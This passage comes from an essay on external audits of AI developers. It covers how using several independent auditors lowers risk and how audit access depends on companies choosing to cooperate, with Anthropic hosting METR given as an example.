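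Outside audits still require trust, but moving some of that trust from the developer to an auditor can reduce risk. An auditor has less to gain than the developer from releasing a dangerous model. It is also easier to trust an auditor to answer a narrow question truthfully than to trust a company with every decision about a powerful technology. Using several auditors helps too. If each of three auditors has a 10 per cent chance of missing or hiding a serious problem, and their failures are independent, all three will fail in only one case in 1,000. Much of that benefit disappears if they use the same methods or fear losing the same client.

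The sceptics' point about cooperation is harder to answer because it applies most to the companies that most need checking. Anthropic chose to give METR a desk and access to its systems, and no law requires it to keep METR there if the findings start to hurt the company.
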